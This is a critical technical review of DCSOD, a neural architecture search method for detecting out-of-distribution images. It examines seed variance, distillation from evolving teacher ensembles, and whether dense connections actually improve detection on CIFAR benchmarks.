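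Zhang, Li and colleagues also got more examples without training more networks, by renumbering the nodes of trained architectures. Each renumbering gives a new description with the same known score, which teaches the predictor that the two are equivalent. With about 800 networks trained on CIFAR-10, this raised Kendall's tau between predicted and measured accuracy from 0.43 to 0.87. The improvement may be exaggerated, because they appear to have added the renumbered copies before splitting the data, so copies of one network could be in both the training and test sets. The average accuracy of the five selected networks rose only from 92.1% to 92.4%. Fu and colleagues don't mention using this technique.

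### Why train each candidate separately?

Fu and colleagues chose a predictor over a supernet to avoid co-adaptation, in which the supernet's shared weights adjust to all the candidates at once. A candidate can then score well because it suits those weights, even if another would do better when trained alone. A predictor learns from networks with separate weights, although its estimates can still be wrong.

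Dong and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence for this concern. They trained every architecture in their space in advance, so they could check what each search method had found. The table gives the average test accuracy on CIFAR-10 of the networks the methods selected, after full training:

| Search method | Weights during the search | Accuracy of the selected network (%) |
|---|---|---|
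| Evolution | Separate | 94.0 |
| Random search | Separate | 93.9 |
| ENAS (reinforcement learning) | Shared | 93.8 |
| Random search | Shared | 91.1 |
| DARTS, simpler version | Shared | 59.8 |

Sharing weights doesn't always fail, since the best result with shared weights is very close to those with separate training. But random search lost almost three percentage points, and DARTS quickly converged on networks with many skip connections, which classified poorly. Dong and colleagues add that shared weights usually distinguish candidates less well as the search space grows, and DCSOD's space is vastly larger than theirs.

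Recent studies from other fields are more favourable to sharing. *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026) compares the two approaches on 50 architectures for models that estimate what students know, and finds that their AUROC rankings agreed almost perfectly. For models that make predictions from hospital records, *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) reports that a supernet preserved the relative performance of 150 architectures, though better for some tasks than for others. Neither study concerns detecting unfamiliar images. Fu and colleagues' choice of a predictor is reasonable, but they did not compare it with a supernet, so the size of its benefit for DCSOD is unknown.

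In *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), scoring a candidate with shared weights takes 2.8 minutes on average, compared with about 24 minutes for training one for 50 epochs and evaluating it. For 2,000 candidates, shared weights would reduce the total from about 800 hours to about 93, excluding the time needed to train the supernet.

To reduce how much the detection score varies between training runs, Fu and colleagues also retrain all of DCSOD's candidates to imitate an ensemble of the best ones. They repeat this three times, for about 8,000 training runs in total. If every run lasts 20 epochs on half the data, the candidates process as many familiar images as 267 trainings of 300 epochs on all the data.

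Ardywibowo and colleagues ran the NADS search, which shares weights, in less than one day on a single GPU, although they then retrained five large models. Fu and colleagues report no computing time. CSCO used four GPU-days for about 800 sampled networks on CIFAR-10. At that rate, 8,000 runs would take about 40 GPU-days, but this is only a rough estimate because the networks and their training differ. The runs within each round are independent, so a laboratory with many GPUs could do them in parallel.

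### What the search leaves fixed

DCSOD searches over the links while keeping the operation at each node fixed. This suits a study of connections because differences between candidates then come from the wiring. CSCO also fixes the operations, to make its results easier to reproduce. But the best wiring for one assignment of operations may not be the best for another. With five convolution nodes and one assignment for all three stages, searching the operations as well would make the space 5⁵ = 3,125 times larger. NADS did search over operations, including pooling, which DCSOD's cells don't offer.

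The wiring also affects the size of the network. A 1 × 1 convolution that turns 16 feature maps into 16 others has 256 weights. If its input is five such groups of maps joined together, it needs 1,280 weights for the same output. A candidate with more links may therefore detect better because it is larger. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, describe the number of weights as a surprisingly hard baseline to beat when ranking architectures by accuracy, since no single quick estimate reliably beats it across different search spaces. CSCO adjusts the width of its final CIFAR-10 network to match the size of its competitors. Fu and colleagues report no network sizes, so their results don't separate the effect of wiring from that of size.

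Using identical cells within a stage makes the search space much smaller. If all nine cells could differ, K = 6 would give 135 possible links and about 4 × 10⁴⁰ architectures. According to *Neural Architecture Search by Learning a Hierarchical Search Space* (2025), researchers adopted repeated cells after noticing that the best hand-designed networks repeat a structure. It describes searching over a network's overall layout as more expressive and more difficult. *Universal Neural Architecture Space* (2025) attributes the weaker networks found in existing spaces to the limited variety of wirings in those spaces. DCSOD is less restricted than NATS-Bench, which uses a single cell design throughout the network.

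For detection, the lack of links between distant cells may matter more than the repetition. Each cell receives only the output of the one before it, so early features must pass through the convolutions in every later cell to reach the final layer. Lee and colleagues found that early features often separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than the final features did. A direct link from an early stage to the classifier would be a natural way to use these early features, but no DCSOD candidate can have one.

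### Can short training replace long training?

Each candidate trains for the equivalent of ten full passes through the training data in each round, while the final network trains for 300. The search therefore assumes that architectures that detect unfamiliar images well after short training will also do so after long training.

Research on accuracy partly supports this assumption. In *An affordable hardware-aware neural architecture search for deploying convolutional neural networks* (2026), training for three epochs selected the same network as training for 100 in over 78% of cases. *Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search with Dual Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that using half the training data or less had little effect on the quality of the networks found for classifying heart recordings. Yang and colleagues corrected a ranking based on untrained networks with early training results,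 which took about 1% of the computation of full training. This raised the ranking's Spearman correlation with final accuracy from 0.93 to 0.95 on one common benchmark.

Similar candidates are harder to rank. *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compares accuracy after one epoch with accuracy after 50. The Spearman correlation was 0.93 for a group of networks trained on three datasets, where some tasks were easier than others. It was 0.50, and not statistically significant, for a group trained only on handwritten digits, whose final accuracies were all within 0.7 percentage points of each other. DCSOD's candidates all have the same dataset and operations, so they are more like the second group.

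Dong and colleagues consider 12 epochs too few to rank architectures reliably. Yet in their experiments with evolution, short training was often the better use of limited search time because trying many more candidates made up for ranking them less accurately. When evolution searched over wiring and operations on CIFAR-10, training each candidate for 200 epochs still gave worse results after 333 hours than training each for 12. When it searched over the number of feature maps, 90-epoch training took the lead after about 22 hours.

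Another problem is that detection, unlike accuracy, can get worse with further training. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, measured FPR95 with the energy score as networks trained on CIFAR-10. In both DenseNets and Wide ResNets, detection was best partway through training, around epoch 60 of 100 in their main example, and then declined while accuracy continued to improve. They attribute the decline to the network memorising unusual training images, which makes it more confident on unfamiliar images too.

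*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) describes a similar pattern in a Wide ResNet trained for different numbers of epochs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising, but it seemed to get worse at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar once training exceeded 200 epochs. DCSOD's final training lasts 300 epochs. The problem also occurs outside classifiers. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained Glow models often matched or beat fully trained ones at detecting unfamiliar images, using a score based on how individual images would change the model's weights.

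A decline that affected all architectures equally would leave their ranking unchanged. But if some reach their best detection earlier than others, training for only 20 epochs may favour the ones that peak early. Outlier exposure and imitation of an ensemble might reduce the decline, though none of these three studies tested DCSOD's training method. Fu and colleagues evaluate the predictor against AUROCs measured after short training, so even perfect predictions could lead to the wrong choice of network for long training. They could test this by training a few dozen candidates for both 20 and 300 epochs and comparing the two AUROC rankings.

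## Is the detection score steady enough to rank architectures?

Training the same architecture twice with different random seeds produces different networks, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. A search usually evaluates each candidate with a single run, so the score it records is the architecture's average score plus a random error from the seed. If these errors vary more than the averages do, the ranking depends more on the seeds than on the architectures.

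### How much do scores vary between runs?

Fu and colleagues tested this for DCSOD by training ten random architectures from their search space on CIFAR-10, each from five seeds for 20 epochs. They measured AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, using MSP, the Mahalanobis score, ODIN and energy. They also tested outlier exposure and a similar method that trains the energy directly, both of which add five epochs of training on extra images. AUROC varied much more between seeds than classification accuracy did, with or without the extra training, although the extra training reduced the variation substantially.

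A large variance between seeds doesn't ruin a ranking if the architectures' average scores also differ a lot. Fu and colleagues don't report how much these averages differed across their ten architectures, so their test can't show whether AUROC ranks architectures less reliably than accuracy does.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained ResNet18 and a much larger Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from ten seeds each. Accuracy barely changed between seeds, but detection scores varied more. With MSP on house numbers, one ResNet18 with 93.3% accuracy had an AUROC of 89.2%, while another with 93.6% accuracy had an AUROC of only 83.7%. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, cite a similar finding by Henriksson and colleagues, that small changes to a network's weights can harm detection while hardly affecting accuracy.

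Suppose a search trained each of the two architectures once. With ten runs of each, there are 100 possible pairs of runs. The last column counts the pairs in which ResNet18 gets the higher AUROC, although its average is lower on all five datasets:

| Unfamiliar data | ResNet18, mean AUROC with MSP (standard deviation) | Wide ResNet, mean AUROC with MSP (standard deviation) | Pairs in the wrong order |
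|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 86.5 (2.5) | 93.9 (1.4) | 0 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 92.5 (0.8) | 96.3 (0.5) | 0 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 90.5 (1.3) | 93.1 (1.3) | 10 |
| Textures | 88.6 (0.7) | 89.8 (1.4) | 27 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 87.8 (0.2) | 88.9 (0.6) | 2 |

Scores on house numbers vary the most between seeds, but there are no wrong pairs because the architectures differ so much. The Wide ResNet has more than three times as many weights as ResNet18. Two candidates from one search space are usually much more alike, so wrong pairs would be more common.

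Fu and colleagues chose AUROC over FPR95 as their measure because it varies less between runs. That alone doesn't make AUROC better for ranking, because the size of the difference between architectures also matters. On textures, FPR95 varied more between seeds than AUROC, but it also differed more between the two architectures, and it put only 7 of the 100 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 27 for AUROC. On iSUN, FPR95 did slightly worse than AUROC, with 14 wrong pairs compared with 10.

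The Mahalanobis score was by far the least steady. On iSUN, one ResNet18 reached an AUROC of 98.6% and another only 44.9%, which is worse than guessing. Fang and colleagues' version of the score also fits weights for several layers using altered training images, which may add to the variation.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) found smaller differences on near-OOD images. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from five seeds, with a detector that combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other signals. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points across seeds. AUROC averaged over three unfamiliar datasets had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, mostly because of house numbers (1.34) and random noise (2.13). The third dataset, 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no close counterpart in CIFAR-10, is the closest to DCSOD's task. The standard deviation of AUROC there was 0.39 points,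 only three times that of accuracy.

The main claim of Ray's paper is that CenterLoss, a training term that pulls the features of each class closer together, harms detection. Removing it raised average AUROC from 93.7% to 94.8%, but both figures come from one seed. Across the five seeds, the version with CenterLoss ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, so luck could account for much of the gain. The evidence is stronger for CIFAR-100 alone, where the gain of 1.2 points is about three times the standard deviation.

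In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) studied this problem on a much larger scale, with detection methods instead of architectures. They ran 1,000 simulations of open-set recognition for each of five methods on a ResNet-18, choosing the familiar classes at random each time. To mimic the common practice of averaging up to five runs, they drew five runs per method from their results, noted which method had the best average, and repeated this 10,000 times. Three of the five methods each had a substantial chance of having the best average.

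They also counted how many simulations it took before a standard statistical test found a significant difference between two methods. Five or fewer were enough for only six pairs of methods, and in several cases even 1,000 were too few. Some of this variation comes from the random choice of classes, which DCSOD avoids by always using the same two datasets. But when Kirchheim and colleagues fixed the classes in a test on handwritten digits and changed only the seed, AUROC still varied considerably.

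### Two architectures one point apart

Suppose architecture A has a true average AUROC of 88% and architecture B has 89%. If the seed raises A's score by 0.8 points and lowers B's by 0.5, the search records 88.8% for A and 88.5% for B, and wrongly ranks A above B.

If seed errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s = 0.85, this is 1.2 points. The true difference of one point is then 0.83 standard deviations, so the worse architecture scores higher about 20% of the time. Averaging n runs of each architecture divides the standard deviation of the difference by √n. With four runs each, it falls to 0.6 points, and the chance of ranking the two architectures wrongly falls to about 5%.

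The table repeats this calculation for three of the standard deviations measured above. The last column gives the number of runs a two-sided t-test at the 5% level needs to detect the difference 80% of the time.

| Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Chance of a wrong order with one run each | Runs of each for a 5% chance of a wrong order | Runs of each for a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
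| 0.39 (Ray, CIFAR-100) | 3% | 1 | 4 |
| 0.85 (Ray, three datasets averaged) | 20% | 4 | 13 |
| 2.53 (ResNet18 with MSP, SVHN) | 39% | 35 | about 100 |

With Ray's 0.13 points for accuracy, a one-point difference would almost never reverse. But a search that measures detection on house numbers might need dozens of runs per candidate to separate architectures that a search for accuracy could separate with one run.

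A neural predictor reduces this problem because it learns from many architectures at once, so the random errors in the scores of similar candidates partly cancel out. The errors still make learning harder. They also make the predictor difficult to evaluate, because the scores used to test it contain the same kind of error.

### Why detection depends more on the seed

Fu and colleagues attribute the variation to the features that a network happens to learn. There are usually several ways to tell the training classes apart, and a network needs only some of them to classify well. One network might recognise trucks mainly by their wheels and windscreens, another by the shape of the cargo area. Both could classify CIFAR-10 trucks equally well, but the second would more easily distinguish them from a CIFAR-100 pickup. The classification loss doesn't favour either set of features, so the seed determines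 which one a network learns.

Fu and colleagues don't test this account by examining the features themselves, but Fang and colleagues provide some indirect support for it. They plotted how the loss changes around the weights reached from different seeds. On familiar images, all the networks lay in regions of similarly low loss, but on unfamiliar images the regions differed greatly.

If different seeds lead to different useful features, combining networks should help. Fang and colleagues averaged the logits of eight ResNet18s, and AUROC with MSP on house numbers rose from an average of 86.5% to 89.2%. Its standard deviation fell from 2.5 to 0.7 points, but this drop exaggerates the benefit because they drew each group of eight from the same ten networks, so any two groups shared at least six.

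They also made ensembles from slightly altered copies of a single trained network. These improved detection less than ensembles of separately trained networks, as the account predicts. But the result doesn't show that the separately trained networks learned different features, because averaging reduces any kind of independent error.

### Learning from the best detectors

DCSOD's remedy is to train the candidates by distillation from an ensemble of good detectors. Fu and colleagues expect the candidates to learn features they might have missed if trained on labels alone.

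The imitation loss for an image x is

D(x) = −Σᵢ Pᵗᵢ(x) · log Pˢᵢ(x),

where Pᵗᵢ and Pˢᵢ are the probabilities that the teachers and the student give to class i. For fixed teachers, it is lowest when the student's probabilities equal theirs. Both sets of probabilities come from a softmax with a temperature of 20. If one logit is 10 higher than the nine others, the softmax gives that class over 99.9% at a temperature of 1, but only 15.5% at 20. The high temperature keeps the most likely class from dominating the loss, so the student also learns how the teachers rate the other classes.

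The full training loss is

L = average over familiar images of [α · D(x) + (1 − α) · CE(label)] + λ · average over extra images of [β · D(x) + (1 − β) · CE(uniform)].

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, between the student's probabilities and the target in brackets. With α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the four terms have these weights and purposes:

- Imitating the teachers on familiar images has a weight of 0.5 and passes on their view of how the classes resemble each other.
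- Matching the correct labels also has a weight of 0.5 and keeps the student accurate even where the teachers are wrong.
- Imitating the teachers on extra images has a weight of 0.1.
- Giving every class the same probability on extra images has a weight of 0.4. This is ordinary outlier exposure.

Fu and colleagues added the third term because a uniform target can be misleading. A van belongs to no CIFAR-10 class, but it is more like a truck than a frog, and training the student to treat the two classes alike may damage features used for classification. Together, the two terms for extra images act like a single target that mixes 20% of the teachers' prediction with 80% of a uniform distribution. Suppose the teachers give a picture of a van 13% for truck, 12% for car and about 9.4% for each of the other eight classes. The combined target is then 10.6% for truck, 10.4% for car and 9.9% for each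 of the others. At a temperature of 20, matching even these small differences requires a truck logit about 1.4 higher than those of the other eight classes.

For networks trained without extra images, λ is 0 and only the first two terms remain.

### How the teachers improve

DCSOD gets its teachers from the candidates themselves, which avoids training separate ones. The procedure, which Fu and colleagues call evolving distillation, has four steps:

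1. Train all 2,000 candidates without teachers and measure their AUROC on validation images.
2. Choose the ten candidates with the highest AUROC and one at random, and average their outputs to form the teacher.
3. Retrain all 2,000 candidates with the distillation loss and measure their AUROC again.
4. Return to step 2 with the new scores, until the candidates have gone through three rounds of distillation.

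The 2,000 architectures stay the same throughout, and only the teachers evolve. The neural predictor is trained on the AUROCs of the last round, and the saved teachers also help train the architecture that the search finally selects. Fu and colleagues report that including a random teacher regularises training and improves exploration.

Variation between seeds does less harm when choosing teachers than when ranking architectures. A network with a mediocre architecture but a lucky seed may still be an excellent teacher, because its trained weights remain in use. Combining different architectures can also improve detection. When Fang and colleagues averaged the logits of a ResNet18 and a Wide ResNet and used the energy score, AUROC on textures rose to 93.5%, from 90.4% and 92.1% for the separate networks. On house numbers, though, the pair reached 95.6%, slightly below the 96.4% of the Wide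 ResNet alone.

### Does the predictor rank candidates better?

Fu and colleagues judge the result by how well the predictor ranks the 300 candidates that they kept out of its training. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.44 therefore means that the predictor gets 72% of pairs right, and a tau of 0.72 means 86%. The table gives tau and Pearson's correlation between predicted and measured values, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data:

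| Quantity predicted | Kendall's tau | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| AUROC with MSP, ordinary training | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| AUROC with outlier exposure | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| AUROC with MSP, distillation | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| AUROC with extra images and distillation | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Distillation makes AUROC almost as predictable as accuracy. Outlier exposure alone helps much less, even though it substantially reduced the variance between seeds in the earlier test. It may also have reduced the differences between architectures, which would leave them almost as hard to rank as before.

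Variation between seeds can also make a predictor look worse than it is. Suppose architectures and seeds each account for half of the variance in measured AUROC, and both effects follow a normal distribution. A predictor that gave the true average AUROC of every architecture would then reach a tau of only 0.5, because it is tested against single runs, which vary with the seed. The predictor with a tau of 0.44 may therefore be closer to the true ranking than its score suggests.

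The correlations also limit how much of the variance in AUROC can come from seeds. A predictor's only input is the architecture, so the square of its correlation can't exceed the share of the variance that architecture explains. That share must be at least about a third with ordinary training (0.57² = 0.32) and two thirds with distillation (0.81² = 0.66).

In a separate comparison of the parts of the loss, adding imitation on familiar images raised tau from 0.44 to 0.67. The uniform target for extra images brought it to 0.71, and imitation on extra images gave 0.73. Most of the improvement therefore came without extra images. The table reports 0.72 for what appears to be the same setting as the 0.67 here, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

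### More candidates or more rounds?

Every round of distillation retrains all the candidates, so on a fixed budget, more rounds mean fewer candidates. Fu and colleagues compared several combinations of roughly equal cost on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using extra images. With 3,000 candidates and no distillation, the predictor was too poor to guide the search. Using 1,800 candidates and one round sharply improved both tau and the AUROC of the final network. Using 900 candidates and three rounds left tau about the same but improved the final network further. With even fewer candidates, the predictor had too little data to learn from.

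Fu and colleagues suggest that the final network kept improving because better teachers also help train it. In another test, they kept 2,000 candidates and increased the number of rounds. Both measures rose but levelled off after three, the number DCSOD uses.

These comparisons omit the simplest alternative, training each candidate several times in the ordinary way and averaging its scores. DCSOD's 8,000 training runs would cover four seeds per candidate, and averaging over them would halve the standard deviation of each candidate's score. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the predictor's improvement required teachers.

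### A steadier ranking may not be a truer one

All the students learn from the same eleven networks, which may make them more alike. If distillation reduced the variation between seeds from 0.8 to 0.2 points but also reduced the differences between architectures from 0.8 to 0.2, the scores would vary less but the ranking would be just as unreliable. The rise in the predictor's correlation makes this extreme case unlikely, since architecture must explain at least two thirds of the variance after distillation.

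More seriously, distillation may change what the ranking measures. A student's AUROC depends partly on how well its architecture can imitate the teachers in 20 epochs. Larger networks and networks wired like the teachers may be better at this. The ranking could therefore be easy to predict but still differ from the ranking after ordinary training. The tau of 0.72 doesn't rule this out, because it compares predictions only with the AUROCs of distilled networks.

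This may not matter for DCSOD's own purpose, because the selected architecture also trains with the saved teachers, so the search should favour architectures that learn well from them. It does matter for the wider question of whether some wirings detect unfamiliar images better, since an architecture that suits these teachers may have no advantage without them.

Fu and colleagues support their claim of greater stability with a plot of the loss around one trained network, where distillation produced a smoother and wider minimum than ordinary training. Repeating the five-seed test with distillation would measure stability directly, but they don't report doing this. The ten architectures in that test already have five ordinary runs each, so it would take only 50 more short runs, plus the compute for the teachers.

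A larger version could test both objections. Training thirty architectures from five seeds with distillation and five without would take 300 runs, less than 4% of the 8,000 in the search. Comparing the variation within architectures to the variation between them would show whether distillation makes them easier to tell apart. Kendall's tau between their average scores with and without distillation would show whether it keeps them in the same order. If tau were high, distillation would be a good way to measure architectures with fewer runs. A low tau despite precise averages would mean that DCSOD finds architectures that learn well from teachers rather than ones that are good detectors in general. Repeating the distilled runs with a second group of teachers, chosen from different candidates, would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of teachers.

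## Do dense connections improve the separation?

Fu and colleagues conclude that dense connections help convolutional networks detect unfamiliar inputs. The network that DCSOD selected had a higher AUROC than every network they compared it with, but it was also the only one trained with teacher networks, so its lead could come from its connections, its training or both.

### How dense connections might help

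A classifier's later layers may discard information that doesn't distinguish the known classes, such as a texture that none of them has, even though it would help identify an unfamiliar image. Dense connections could preserve this information by passing early features forward to later layers.

In the 100-layer DenseNet that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR, the classifier receives 342 features, of which 192 come from the last dense block and 150 from the transition layer before it. The network's first convolution produces 24 feature maps. Each of the three dense blocks has 16 layers that add 12 maps each, or 192 per block, and a transition layer after each of the first two blocks halves the total. The count therefore goes from 24 to 216, then 108, 300, 150 and finally 342.

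To test whether layers use the early features they receive, Huang and colleagues measured the average size of the weights in a trained 40-layer DenseNet. Layers used the outputs of much earlier layers in the same block. But the layers of the second and third blocks gave the least weight to the outputs of the transition layers, and the classifier relied most on the latest feature maps.

MSP and energy scores depend only on the logits, so they would gain little from features that the classifier hardly uses. Scores based on distances between features, such as the Mahalanobis score, don't involve the classifier's weights. If carrying early features forward helps detection, dense networks should do especially well with distance-based scores.

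Dense connections also shorten the path from the training loss back to the early layers. Huang and colleagues compare this to attaching a classifier to every layer, which pushes early layers to learn features that separate the classes. That may explain the high accuracy of DenseNets, but it could help or harm detection, since features that separate the known classes may not distinguish them from unknown ones.

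### Do intermediate layers contain useful information?

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested intermediate layers in several large pretrained networks, most of them transformers. They fed each layer's features into the network's own final classifier or projection, without retraining anything, and computed a familiarity score. With ImageNet as the familiar data, a single earlier layer seldom did better than the last one.

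Averaging the scores of several layers helped most with CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with captions. Meza De la Jara and colleagues chose the combination of layers whose scores on familiar images were most concentrated, a method that requires no unfamiliar images. For one CLIP model, this reduced average FPR95 over four unfamiliar datasets from 45.6% to 29.0%. Combining layers hardly changed the results for vision transformers trained on class labels.

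Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute the difference to variety among a model's layers. The layers of CLIP models differed considerably but still tended to predict the same class. The layers of the transformers trained on labels were more redundant, and the early ones gave nearly equal probabilities to all classes. DCSOD's networks also learn from class labels, so the result for CLIP may not apply to them.

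However, this test puts early layers at a disadvantage because the final classifier never learned to interpret their features. Lee and colleagues found early features useful in convolutional networks when they computed each class's typical features separately at every layer. A dense connection also lets a network learn to use early features. Neither study varied the connections, so neither shows whether adding dense connections improves detection.

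### Keeping different inputs apart

Another argument for skip connections is that they can help keep different inputs distinct. If a network maps an unfamiliar image to the same final features as a familiar one, no score computed from those features can tell them apart. A skip connection can prevent this if the layers it bypasses don't stretch the distances between inputs too much.

Suppose a block turns x into x + F(x), and the outputs of F for two inputs never differ by more than c times the distance between the inputs, with c below 1. Then, for any inputs x and y,

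(1 − c)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖(x + F(x)) − (y + F(y))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − y‖.

The skip connection alone would preserve the distance ‖x − y‖ between the inputs, and F can reduce it by at most c‖x − y‖. If c is 0.5, two inputs 10 units apart remain at least 5 units apart after one block. The guaranteed distance shrinks quickly with depth, to about 0.01 units after ten blocks, although the actual distance may be much larger.

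SNGP (2020) and DDU (2021), which estimate uncertainty with a single network, build on this property. Both limit how much the layers of a residual network can stretch their input, then assess an image by comparing its features with those of the training data.

Joining feature maps gives a stronger guarantee than adding them. If a layer passes on x and F(x) side by side, the squared distance between two outputs is

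‖x − y‖² + ‖F(x) − F(y)‖²,

which is never smaller than ‖x − y‖², whatever F does. A dense block that passes on all its feature maps therefore can't bring two inputs closer together. The transition layer after it can, because it compresses the joined maps.

DCSOD's cells have neither guarantee. They pass on only the results of convolutions, so two different inputs can become identical at any node, and Fu and colleagues do not limit how much a convolution may stretch or shrink distances. The reasoning behind SNGP and DDU therefore does not support DCSOD's wiring.

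Even a perfect guarantee would only preserve distances between input images, which may reflect little about their content. In raw pixels, a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 can be closer to a CIFAR-10 truck than two CIFAR-10 trucks are to each other. Preserving distances keeps the information needed to separate the images, but the network must still learn to use it.

### How DCSOD compares with other networks

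Fu and colleagues compared DCSOD with three hand-designed networks and three other architecture searches. The table gives AUROC in percent, with one CIFAR dataset as the familiar data and the other as the unfamiliar data. "Extra images" means outlier exposure, which DCSOD combines with distillation.

| Network | CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10, extra images | CIFAR-100, MSP | CIFAR-100, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
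| ResNet-110 | 86.4 | 92.1 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| Wide ResNet-40-2 | 87.5 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| DenseNet-100-12 | 87.9 | 92.7 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| Random search | 88.3 | 92.3 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| Evolution | 88.9 | 93.2 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| Neural predictor, ordinary training | 88.1 | 92.4 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| DCSOD | 90.6 | 95.8 | 89.2 | 95.1 |

Among the hand-designed networks, DenseNet had the highest AUROC in three of the four columns. With MSP, its lead over the Wide ResNet was 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100, even though the Wide ResNet classified more accurately on both datasets. This is the paper's most favourable evidence for standard dense wiring, but it is weak. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.39 points in Ray's closest test, and Fu and colleagues report no repeated runs for these results. The networks also differ in depth and width.

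With MSP, evolution improved on DenseNet by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points on CIFAR-100, while random search improved on it by 0.4 and 0.9 points. None of these networks learned from teachers, so the gains come from the architectures or from chance. The predictor with ordinary training did no better than random search, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the predictor's poor ranking of candidates.

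The gaps between all these networks are small compared with DCSOD's lead in detection on CIFAR-100. Whatever improved DCSOD's detection had almost no effect on its classification accuracy. It classified 95.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the Wide ResNet, and 78.3% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 78.1%.

In their text, Fu and colleagues overstate three of DCSOD's four leads over evolution. Without extra images, they report average leads of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on CIFAR-100, counting both MSP and the Mahalanobis score. According to their own results, these are the leads over the predictor with ordinary training, and the leads over evolution are 1.75 and 12.25 points. With extra images, they report a lead of 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, but this is again the lead over the predictor, and the lead over evolution is 2.6. The fourth figure, 15.6 points on CIFAR-100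 with extra images, is correct.

### Is the gain due to wiring or training?

Fu and colleagues also added the parts of their training method one at a time, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data:

| Training | Predictor's Kendall's tau | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.44 | 88.1 | 94.8 |
| Plus imitation of teachers on familiar images | 0.67 | 89.4 | 95.1 |
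| Plus extra images with a uniform target | 0.71 | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Plus imitation of teachers on extra images | 0.73 | 95.8 | 95.1 |

Each addition can raise AUROC by helping the predictor rank the candidates, so that the search finds a better architecture, or by improving the training of the selected architecture. Kendall's tau helps separate these two effects because it measures ranking quality.

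The ranking improved most in the first step, but AUROC rose by only 1.3 points. The other two steps raised AUROC by 6.4 points, about five sixths of the total gain of 7.7 points, while tau rose by just 0.06. The search can hardly have improved much in those two steps, so most of the 6.4 points probably comes from how the final network was trained.

The main comparison includes one combination missing from this test, the predictor with outlier exposure but no teachers, which led to a network with an AUROC of 92.4%. Adding imitation on familiar images raised tau from 0.51 to 0.71 but raised AUROC by only 1.3 points, to 93.7%. The gain was the same without the extra images, and in both cases it includes the effects of a much better ranking and better-trained final networks.

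That figure is uncertain, because Fu and colleagues give two results for what they describe as the same settings. DCSOD without extra images has an AUROC of 90.6% in the main comparison and 89.4% here. If 90.6% is right, the first step added 2.5 points. The 1.2-point discrepancy is larger than evolution's lead over DenseNet.

Training a DenseNet with DCSOD's saved teachers would show how much the searched wiring contributes. Fu and colleagues did not do this for any hand-designed network, although each would have needed only one more 300-epoch run. A randomly chosen network from the search space would be an equally useful comparison. They had already retrained 2,000 such networks with teachers, but they don't report how much the AUROCs varied. If a typical candidate came close to the best one, the choice of wiring would matter little.

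Results from another laboratory suggest that a hand-designed network can come close to DCSOD. In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a Wide ResNet-40-2, the design used in Fu and colleagues' comparison. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 99 epochs, then for another 50 with outlier exposure, using twice as many outlier images as CIFAR-10 images in each batch. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the network reached an AUROC of 94.9%.

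Fu and colleagues measured 93.0% for this architecture with outlier exposure. A different recipe thus appears to add almost two points, and it brings a network designed without search to within 0.9 points of DCSOD. Both groups took their extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, so their source doesn't explain the difference.

### Are denser networks better detectors?

Fu and colleagues do not relate AUROC to the number of links. They show a few cells from top-performing networks and describe their wiring as versatile, but so few examples can't show that these cells are denser than usual. Even a random cell contains about half of the possible links if each is equally likely to be present or absent. The search also treats every pattern of links as a separate candidate, so the best cells could be sparse, and the search's success would not mean that more links are better.

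Answering this question would require no further training, because Fu and colleagues already have the wiring and AUROC of 2,000 candidate networks. That is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.06 between AUROC and the number of links. Adding links also adds weights, so the analysis would have to compare networks of similar size.

### The jump on CIFAR-100

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and no extra images, the six other networks have AUROCs between 74.1% and 77.1% with MSP, while DCSOD reaches 89.2%. The connections between layers are unlikely to account for most of this gap, because neither random search nor evolution found a network with an AUROC close to DCSOD's.

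The teachers may have had an advantage that is not apparent from the comparison. Fu and colleagues describe an algorithm that first trains all the candidates with outlier exposure and then chooses the teachers. For the results without outlier data, they gave the outlier images no weight in the student's loss, which kept these images out of the student's training but not the teachers'.

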